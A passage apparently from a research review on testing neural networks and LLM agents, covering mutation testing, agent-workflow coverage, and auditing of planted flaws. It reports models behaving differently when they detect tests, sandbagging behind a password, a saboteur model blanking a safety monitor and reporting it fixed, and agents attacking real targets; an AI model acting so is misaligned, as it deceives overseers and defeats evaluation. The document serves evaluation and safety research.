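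- In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.
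- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it studied the behaviour of only one model in depth.

The link between suspicion and refusal could come partly from the prompts, because a blatantly harmful request looks like a test and is also one a model would refuse anyway. Experiments that alter activations avoid this problem, but suppressing a model's suspicion might also make it less careful with real harmful requests. These experiments are good evidence that test awareness can matter, but weaker evidence about how much it changes ordinary test results.

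Even a modest effect would distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the scenarios it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the scenarios, testers will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

A new version that recognises 98% of them but is otherwise identical will score 1.06%. It will seem to misbehave about 18% less, although its behaviour in situations it believes are real has not improved.

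Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two incidents in which Claude agents attacked real, unauthorised targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests. The agents sometimes appeared to believe that the people they were attacking were simulated.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

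### What an artificial input can still show

A defender of test generators can fairly reply that attackers don't care whether an input is realistic. Riccio and Tonella similarly consider tools that alter pixels more relevant to security than to ordinary use. If a nonsense string makes a chatbot give instructions for making a weapon, the failure is real, because anybody can type the same string.

The attacker still has to be able to deliver the input. Changing individual pixels is easy in an uploaded file and much harder in the view from a car's camera. The attacker also gains nothing by rewording a harmful request into a harmless one, so label preservation matters for security tests even when realism doesn't.

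| Kind of input | What a failure can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from real use | An estimate of how often the system fails in that use | A claim about deliberate attacks |
| Generated, valid, label kept | The system can fail on an input it should handle | How often this happens in use |
| Generated, valid, label changed | Nothing, until somebody supplies the new right answer | That the system made an error |
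| Generated, invalid | The system doesn't reject bad inputs, or an attacker could exploit it | That it fails on the inputs it was built for |
| Safety scenario the model recognises as a test | The model can behave this way in some circumstances | How it behaves when it believes the situation is real |

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. If the model sabotages a project in an obviously artificial scenario, developers learn that it is capable of sabotage and can investigate why it did so. If it behaves well, they can't tell from that result whether it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

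## Does mutation testing show how good a neural network's test suite is?

A system can pass its tests because it works or because the tests are too weak to reveal its faults. Mutation testing checks for weak tests by planting faults and counting how many the tests detect. Like neuron coverage, the mutation score is an adequacy criterion, but it measures whether tests fail when something is wrong rather than which parts of the network they activate.

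### Planted faults in ordinary programs

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its code checks whether the total is "at least 50". Tests with orders of £20 and £80 both pass. A mutation operator, a rule for making one small change, turns the check into "more than 50". Both tests still pass, so this mutant survives, and the developer learns that the suite would miss a mistake at the boundary. Adding a test with an order of exactly £50 kills the mutant.

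This shows that the suite can detect planted faults. To conclude that it can also detect real ones, testers rely on two assumptions from the 1970s. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble their real mistakes. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

Both have some support in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites research on Java projects in which suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, and research at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also caught real bugs. However, the 2026 study of LLM-written programs described earlier found mutation testing to be a weak predictor.

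### DeepMutation: faults in the data, the code and the weights

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to adapt mutation testing to neural networks. It defines eight operators that plant a fault before training. Five change the training data, for example by mislabelling some images, deleting some or adding noise. Three change the training code by removing a layer, adding one or removing a layer's activation functions. The tester must then retrain the network to obtain the mutant.

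Eight more operators change a network that is already trained, which is much quicker. They can add small random amounts to some weights, shuffle the weights leading into a neuron, swap two neurons or block a neuron's output.

A test input kills a mutant if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant does not. With thousands of test images, at least one will nearly always do this, so almost every suite would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues therefore counted the classes in which the tests exposed an error:

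mutation score = (killed classes, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If the tests expose errors on three of the ten digits in one mutant of a digit classifier and seven in another, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. Ma and colleagues also discarded mutants that failed more than 20% of the tests, because these differed too much from the original.

An experiment to check the score compared suites sampled evenly from ten classes with suites of the same size in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The even suites always scored higher. This is a weak test because the score counts classes, and an uneven suite of 1,000 images has only about 22 images from each of the other nine classes, compared with 100 in an even suite. A developer could find this imbalance by counting the labels.

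A deeper problem is that a mutant made before training may fail on an image because the network was retrained, rather than because of the planted fault. For a classifier of small colour photographs, such mutants failed on an average of 17.2% of the test images that the original network had classified correctly, but on only 3.8% of the training images it had classified correctly. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that the test images were better at exposing faults. But the original network was only 78.3% accurate on test images, so a second copy trained in the same way, with no planted fault, would probably also have failed on many of the test images that the first copy got right.

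### Why training randomness breaks the simple kill

Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so two runs of the same correct code produce networks that disagree on some inputs. Suppose a retrained copy fails on 0.5% of the images the original gets right. If these errors are independent, a suite of 1,000 such images has a 99% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one that the copy gets wrong, so it will almost always "kill" a mutant that has no fault.

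Changing the weights of a trained network avoids retraining, but the result still depends on which trained copy the tester starts from and which weights the operator happens to change. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that such mutants are often unstable when testers repeat the training or apply the same operator again.

Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) replaced the simple criterion for killing a mutant with a statistical one in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*. The tester trains the original and the mutant n times each, measures each copy's accuracy on the test suite, and compares the two groups. The suite kills the mutant only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

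In this invented example, the tester trains each version five times:

| Version | Accuracy in each run (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1, 98.4, 98.0, 98.3, 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Mutant A | 97.6, 97.9, 97.5, 97.8, 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Mutant B | 98.2, 98.0, 98.3, 97.9, 98.1 | 98.1 |

A tester who compared only the second run of the original with the third would see accuracy fall by 0.4 points with no fault at all. Cohen's d measures the size of a difference by dividing the gap between the averages by the typical spread of the runs (the standard deviation), which is 0.158 for all three versions. For mutant A,

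d = (98.2 − 97.7) / 0.158 ≈ 3.2

A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons (p ≈ 0.001), so the suite kills mutant A. Mutant B survives because its d is about 0.6 and its p is about 0.35.

A later tool, DeepCrime, runs each version 20 times and requires p to be below 0.05 and d to be at least 0.5. With 20 runs, p falls below 0.05 only when d is more than 0.6, so the condition on d has no effect.

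The statistical kill solves the randomness problem, but it uses only the average accuracy over the suite. Suppose a planted fault makes the network fail every time on one rare kind of image, and the suite of 10,000 images contains five of that kind. Accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. With the same spread as above, d is only 0.3, and the mutant survives 20 runs even though those five tests fail in every run. A safety tester would want to count that fault as detected.

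Adding tests can also make a killed mutant survive. Suppose d is 0.8, enough for a kill with 20 runs, and the tester doubles the suite with images that the fault does not affect. If accuracy on the new images varies between runs as much as accuracy on the old ones, and independently of it, the difference in mean accuracy halves while the standard deviation falls by less than a third. d then drops to about 0.57, and the mutant survives. Kim and colleagues criticised Neural Coverage for the same defect.

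Jahangirova and Tonella tested 20 mutation operators and found 17 of them potentially useful, but only with suitable settings. For example, an operator may produce a mutant that even the weakest test suite kills, or one that no suite can kill, depending on how much data it changes.

### DeepCrime: faults taken from developers' records

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, based their mutation operators on real human mistakes, which Ma and colleagues had said their own operators were not meant to imitate. They drew on three published collections of real faults, taken from sources such as Stack Overflow, GitHub and interviews with developers. They left out faults that always crash the program, since any test would detect those. This gave them 35 operators, and they built 24 into the tool. These include mislabelling training data, setting the learning rate too low, training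 for the wrong number of rounds and choosing the wrong loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce).

Many of these faults can be mild or severe, so DeepCrime searches for the mildest version that a set of inputs can kill. When the fault is missing training data, it first deletes 99% of the data. If the inputs kill that mutant, it tries 49.5%, and it continues halving the remaining range.

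The mutation score compares the test suite with the training data, which Humbatova and colleagues expect to be the most sensitive inputs available. In their example, the training data can kill every mutant with more than 5% of the data deleted, while the test suite needs at least 25%. The score for this operator is

(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.74 / 0.94 ≈ 0.79

and the overall score is the average across operators.

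Using the training data as the standard excludes harmless mutants, because a planted fault counts only if it changes the model's results on that data. It also excludes faults that matter only on inputs the training data lacks. If a driving model's training data contains no night scenes, a fault that affects only night driving will not lower the score of a test suite that also lacks night scenes.

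Humbatova and colleagues found that weakening a test suite changed DeepCrime's score much more than that of DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks. But DeepCrime requires a great deal of training. In the TEASMA study, mutation analysis of one small digit classifier took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++.

### What is the program, and what is the test?

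In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) question whether these methods are mutation testing at all. In the classical method, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone. But training a network resembles writing the tests first and then revising the program until it passes them. On that view, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program and the labelled training data are the tests, so changing the labels changes the tests.

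Mutation operators clearly alter the program only when they change a trained network, and Panichella and Liem consider some of those operators unrealistic. Training software follows a fixed procedure, so it will never duplicate a layer or swap an activation function partway through.

They also doubt that the two classical assumptions carry over. Nobody can say whether a network is "close to correct", since even a perfect score on the test data doesn't show that it behaves as people intend. It also isn't clear which mutants are simple, because a small change to the data can alter a huge number of weights. Some of the most important mistakes aren't small either. For example, biased data collection can lead to discriminatory decisions, even though the bias isn't visible in any single data point.

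A reasonable answer to the objection about tests is to treat the training data and code together as the program, and the separate test data as the tests. Developers normally judge a network on those test data, and DeepCrime leaves them unchanged when it alters the training data. The doubts about realism are more serious, and only a comparison with real faults can settle them.

### How closely do planted faults resemble real ones?

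Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 study, using 86 faults from four public collections that pair a faulty version with its fix. They planted faults in the fixed versions with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ and used five trained copies of every version. For each test input, they calculated a killing probability, the share of the five comparisons in which the fixed network was right and the faulty one was wrong. If m is an input's killing probability for the mutant and f is its killing probability for the real fault, then

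coupling strength = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

with each sum taken over all the test inputs. Suppose three inputs have killing probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the mutant and 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for the real fault. The smaller values add up to 1, the mutant's to 1.6 and the larger values to 2.6. Coupling strength is 1/1.6, or about 0.63, and similarity is 1/2.6, or about 0.38.

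For most of DeepCrime's operators, the median coupling strength was between 0.5 and 0.6, but median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The best DeepMutation++ operators reached about 0.5 for coupling but stayed below 0.2 for similarity. DeepCrime's median similarity was at least as high as DeepMutation++'s on 64 of the 86 faults. Planting faults before training therefore produces more realistic mutants on average, but a typical mutant and its real counterpart mostly fail on different inputs.

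The coupling figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a mutant can score well even if it has nothing to do with the real fault. If a real fault is so severe that the network fails on every input, f is always 1 and every mutant has a perfect coupling strength. Inputs that are hard for any retrained network also raise both measures.

The faults described as real are not always real either. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked five collections of faults against their original sources. They required the faulty code, the fix and the training data to match the source, and the training data to be realistic. They also checked whether DeepCrime's operators could recreate each fault, alone or in combination.

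| Collection | Faults analysed | Met all four conditions | DeepCrime could recreate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 11 | 19 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 2 | 19 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 29 | 23 |
| SFData | 142 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 305 | 47 (15.4%) | 62 (20%) |

In one case, a developer asked why a model for predicting toxicity never gave negative values. The developer's data was unavailable, so the collection's training data for this case is the list of correct answers printed in the question, split into eight columns.

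Ahmed and colleagues took 67 of their 86 faults from DeepLocalize, DeepFD and Defects4ML. The low similarity they found between mutants and real faults may therefore be partly due to faults that were badly reconstructed, rather than to unrealistic mutants.

The 20% in the last column is low partly because of two collections. SFData consists of faults in the shapes of data arrays, which often crash the program, and DeepCrime deliberately leaves out crashes. TFBugs2018 uses a software framework that DeepCrime does not support. Without these two collections, the share rises to 43%. But the faults in the five collections averaged 1.8 separate mistakes each, while DeepCrime plants one at a time, so testers still depend on some form of the coupling effect.

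Jahangirova and colleagues dropped the two conditions on training data for SFData, then tried to reproduce 90 of the faults and succeeded with 49. About 84% of the faults they analysed came from Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow faults are a poor sample of the mistakes that get past an experienced team's checks and reach users.

### Cheaper and better-chosen mutants

Several groups have tried to make mutation testing faster. MuFF changes trained networks with two new operators that suppress weights or neurons, and automatically checks that the mutants are stable. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it generates mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime but is slightly less sensitive to test suite quality.

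Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, chose operator settings that had often produced mutants both hard to kill and similar to real faults. They selected the settings using three collections and tested them on a fourth. The number of mutants fell from 4,939 to 2,194, and the share that scored well on both qualities rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. The selection saves more than half the work, but the remaining mutants are typically about as unlike real faults as before. Hard-to-kill mutants were not reliably more realistic, so a tester who keeps only the hardest ones can't assume they represent real faults.

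Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a network on 25,252 pairs of original and mutant networks to predict how a fault planted before training would change the final weights. The tool can then apply the predicted change to a new network without retraining it. They also tried random changes of the same overall size, a control that the 2025 study had lacked. The table gives the median similarity to 12 real faults:

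| Method | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes to the weights | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Most surprisingly, DeepCrime's carefully researched faults were hardly more similar to real faults than random changes were. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 faults. Two of them had a similarity of zero for every method, and their test sets were almost useless. One test set had only seven inputs, and the other had 200 inputs but only two distinct ones.

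### What a mutation score predicts

The strongest evidence for the mutation score concerns other planted faults. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, generated new tests to kill mutants that had survived the original suite. In one experiment they left out one mutant at a time, generated tests using only the others and checked whether the enlarged suite killed the mutant they had left out. On average, it did so 82% of the time. This supports a version of the coupling effect, but the same tool produced all the mutants, and a developer's mistake may be less like them than they are like each other.

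In TEASMA, mutation scores calibrated for each network predicted fault detection better than latent-space coverage did, which is some evidence beyond planted faults. The realism studies compare individual mutants with individual faults, so they can't show whether an uncalibrated score predicts the detection of real faults. Testing that would require comparing many equal-sized suites, as Chen and colleagues did for coverage, but with real faults instead of adversarial inputs.

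A low score is easier to use, because a surviving mutant is a specific example of damage that the suite missed. Suppose a developer deletes a quarter of the training data, the network gets measurably worse on the remaining data, and the test results don't change. The suite would probably also miss an accidental loss of the same data, however rare such accidents are.

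## Can planted faults grade the tests of LLM agents?

Systems built from LLM agents are partly readable, because their developers write down which agents exist, which tools each one may or may not use, and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. Testers can count these parts and plant faults in them one at a time, much as they do with ordinary code. The language model inside each agent needs a different method, because it is a neural network, and nobody can read a neural network's decisions and change one of them.

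### Covering the written structure

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn the configuration of an agent system into a graph and list what a test suite should exercise. Their main example is an airline's customer service system from OpenAI's public code samples. A triage agent receives every request. It passes general questions to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, and seat changes to a booking agent, which can update seats. Both can hand the conversation back. This gives 13 obligations:

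| Obligation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach each agent | 3 | A request gets to the booking agent |
| Use each allowed tool | 2 | The booking agent updates a seat |
| Probe each restriction | 4 | A request tempts the FAQ agent to update a seat |
| Make each handoff | 4 | The triage agent passes a question to the FAQ agent |

Coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test meets. A test covers a restriction only if the record contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt. The absence of a forbidden call isn't enough, because the agent may never have come close to making one.

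For each obligation, a language model writes a customer's message that doesn't name the agent or tool. The program runs the message and checks whether the expected event occurred. If it didn't, the model is given the record and tries again, up to five times. In another system, the goal was to make one assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages failed because the original assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked to be connected to somebody who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed over.

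Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten systems with 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 obligations. The tests triggered 45 of the 65 allowed uses of tools and 31 of the 41 handoffs. They also got agents to attempt the forbidden call for 23 of the 248 restrictions, each a specific weakness for developers to fix. For the other 225, the intended agent never attempted the forbidden call, so the tests don't show whether a block would have stopped it.

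Even full coverage would leave a lot untested. The booking agent meets its obligation by calling the seat tool, whether or not it moves the right passenger to the right seat. Each obligation needs only one successful message, so the tests may never include long conversations or unusual sequences of handoffs. If the configuration neither allows nor forbids an agent to use a tool, that agent-tool pair creates no obligation.

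A test can pass even when the agent's answer is wrong. In a further experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return garbled data, which the agent sometimes turned into a plausible-looking reply. The test still passed because it only checked that the agent had called the tool, had not crashed, and had given a substantial reply that did not reveal the raw error.

### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

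Coverage shows that a test exercised a handoff, but not that the test would detect a fault in it. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore planted faults in the same ten systems, using 14 mutation operators. Four operators change handoffs, for example by removing or reversing one. Four change tools or access to them, three change restrictions, and three remove an agent or tamper with agents' instructions. The airline system alone yields 35 mutants.

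They used three criteria for killing a mutant:

- By structure, a test kills the mutant if the agents use different tools, make different handoffs or trigger different restrictions.
- By outcome, it kills the mutant if the agent now fails at a request it used to complete, or the reverse, or if the order of the steps changes.
- By safety, it kills the mutant if an agent succeeds in making a tool call that the original system forbade.

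Each test ran three times on each version, and at least two of the mutant's runs had to meet the criterion. This majority vote filters out some random variation but also hides failures that occur in a minority of runs.

The experiment used 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs, all with gpt-4.1-mini. It compared four test suites, each drawn from the list of 403 obligations. The numbers in brackets show how many mutants count towards each score.

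| Test suite | Structure (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) | Deleted restrictions, by outcome (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test: agents within two handoffs of the start, and their tools | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| Random tenth of the obligations | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 | 0.190 |
| Task test: each agent once, with at most one tool each | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 | 0.200 |
| All obligations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

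The most worrying result is in the safety column. At least one test in the full list could trigger a forbidden call in 177 mutants, but the best of the smaller suites did so in about 99 of them. A developer using that suite would have seen no forbidden call in the other 78 or so, and might have released a system with a hole in its permissions. Ordinary requests rarely push an agent towards a tool it shouldn't use, so a suite needs tests written for that purpose.

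The scores in the last column are even lower. They show that the tests seldom noticed any change in the agent's answer or steps, not that they missed forbidden calls. One operator turns a restriction into a permission, after which the call works, while another only deletes the restriction. The tool then stays unavailable because nothing permits it, so these mutants can't make a forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain the low scores partly by saying that agents seldom take a forbidden action unprompted once it is allowed, which doesn't fit their own definition of this fault. For restrictions that became permissions, the smaller suites scored between 0.49 and 0.62 by outcome.

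### Why the full suite had to score 1.000

A mutant counts towards a score only if at least one test in the full suite kills it, so the full suite always scores 1.000. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this and use that score only as a reference point. The tests and the mutants also come from the same graph, and for every handoff that an operator can remove, the full suite has a test that requires that handoff.

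The full suite does well when the excluded mutants are put back, and these results are more informative than the 1.000 because they could have been poor. The suite triggered a forbidden call in 116 of the 126 mutants that turned a restriction into a permission. It detected a change in outcome in 37 of the 47 mutants that erased an agent's instructions.

The comparison with the smaller suites doesn't control for size, a flaw that Chen and colleagues corrected in studies of neuron coverage. The full suite has 403 tests and the random one has about 40. The researchers also derived the smoke and task suites from the graph as stand-ins for real developers' tests, which might do better or worse.

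As with retrained networks, some of the kills may be due to chance. Suppose an agent takes its usual steps on 80% of runs and different ones on 20%. If a tester compares the unaltered system with itself, at least two of three runs will differ from the usual steps with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

With ten such tests, the chance that at least one "kills" a system with no fault is about 67%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that individual kills can be flaky but don't report how often this happens. Running the original system as if it were a mutant would measure that rate.

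The larger limitation is that every mutant runs the same language model. A high score shows that the tests would detect a missing handoff or a misdirected tool, but not that they would detect a model that invents refund policies or conceals its mistakes. Developers can also find many of the configuration faults without running any agents, by comparing the current configuration with the last version they approved. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say they took their fault types from agent software and issue reports, but they don't say how often each type occurs.

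### Flaws planted in the model itself

To find out whether an evaluation would detect a bad disposition, researchers train one into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. The altered model, called a model organism, corresponds to a mutant in mutation testing, and the audit corresponds to the test suite. In an early auditing game, run by Marks and others in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. The game included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly flag one.

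*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to a set that included models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during an evaluation to look less capable than they are. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

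The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same number it would have got right by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

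In the second phase, training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the evaluation restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it.

The results were much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and kept two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed. An automated auditor, an internal version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then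 had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

This is encouraging, but three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, because an audit with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). The saboteurs also weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, whereas Taylor's red team was trying to defeat the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues present their result only as evidence about open sabotage.

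The automated auditor's summary reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the clear cases. The researcher found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. DeepCrime's statistical test for killing a mutant can also hide clear cases by averaging. A safety audit needs to report its worst cases as well as its averages.

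### Letting agents do the auditing

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Automated auditors can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three:

- An investigator solved the game by Marks and others in 13% of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.
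- A second agent wrote evaluations for behaviours that a researcher had specified. In 88% of runs, its evaluation could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it.
- A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts.

The second agent's result is the closest to ordinary mutation testing, because the planted behaviour is used directly to grade a test. It also checks construct validity, by showing whether an evaluation of sycophancy gives a worse score to a model known to be sycophantic. The investigator's result may overstate how well the agent performs, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

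*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways.

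The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many openings for a text and had the audited model continue them without the usual chat format.

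Results vary widely around these averages. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tool rankings can also change quickly. A tool that makes the model more honest by altering its activations scored only about 0.35 to 0.39 on document-trained models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports about 0.83 to 0.91 with an improved version.

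The detection rate determines how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the audit never flags a harmless model. If the audit finds 86.6% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%. To know which rate applies, the developer has to know which of the planted flaws a real one would resemble. AuditBench also can't test the assumption that the audit never flags a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

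### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

There is good evidence that some planted flaws are too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 altered models. They ran each model and its unaltered original on 10,000 pieces of random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other for only the first few tokens. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on sequences of numbers that made it fond of cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to cats.

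An automated investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training on many examples with the same theme. A flaw that emerges during long and varied training might leave no such trace, so these experiments could make a tool that relies on traces look better than it is.

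Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that researchers usually check whether the planted behaviour appears, but not what else the training damaged. They examined 80 small models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no. In one example, a model trained this way couldn't explain its decision, so an auditor learned nothing by questioning it.

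Wang and colleagues measured how well the auditors did with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, on a second collection of 19 models. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tester who tried the logit lens only on models that had lost much of this knowledge might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

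The two groups recommend different remedies. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations could make the model worse at conversation, and they prefer to average the altered weights with the original ones. Both remedies are meant to make the altered model more like the original, but neither guarantees that the planted flaw resembles one that nobody planted.

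The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a method that detected both kinds of flaw. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allow only a small share of the trainable weights to change. They expect a model that already has the tendency to pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

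R = (behaviour score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

The method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their unaltered original. Kane and colleagues then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search through many prompts had discovered this behaviour, and nobody is known to have planted it. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

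The method also distinguished Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't. This suggests that planted and natural tendencies can be alike, at least in how easily training brings them out. But the evidence comes from two natural behaviours that researchers already knew about. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it, so the method can't reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of.

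Anthropic's auditing agents offer similar support, since the one that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found unplanted ones that the company described in its system card for Claude 4. Neither result shows that a detection rate for planted flaws applies to natural ones. Researchers could test this by collecting flaws that were discovered only after models were released, then having auditors who don't know about those flaws run the same audits on the models. If the tools that do best on planted flaws also did best on these, a high score on AuditBench would be much better evidence that an audit works.

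## Do tests of a model on its own predict how the whole system behaves?

DeepXplore, DeepTest and most of the other early tools tested networks offline, meaning they gave a network stored inputs and checked each answer separately. Online testing puts the network in control of something, usually a simulated car, so that each answer affects the next input. Offline tests need far fewer resources, and developers can run them as soon as training ends. But they are good evidence of how a car will drive only if a network that does well on stored images also drives well.

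### The same scenarios, offline and online

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, checked this with two of the Udacity steering models, Autumn and Chauffeur. They used a commercial driving simulator to generate 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and tested each model on each scenario in two ways:

- **Offline:** The simulator produced a series of images and worked out the right steering angle for each from the shape of the road. A model passed if its angles were wrong by less than 2.5 degrees on average.
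- **Online:** The model steered the simulated car. It passed if the car never strayed more than about one metre from the centre of its lane.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) added a third model, Komanda. Their 90 scenarios included every pair of values for the 32 attributes that described a scenario.

| Study and model | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
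|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| 2021, Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| 2021, Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 34% to 63% of scenarios, and the offline test was more lenient in all but two of these. In those two, both results were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

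Passing the offline test was very weak evidence of safe driving. In the 2021 study, the car strayed too far in 150 of the 194 cases where the model had passed offline (77%), compared with 74 of the 76 cases where the model had failed offline (97%).

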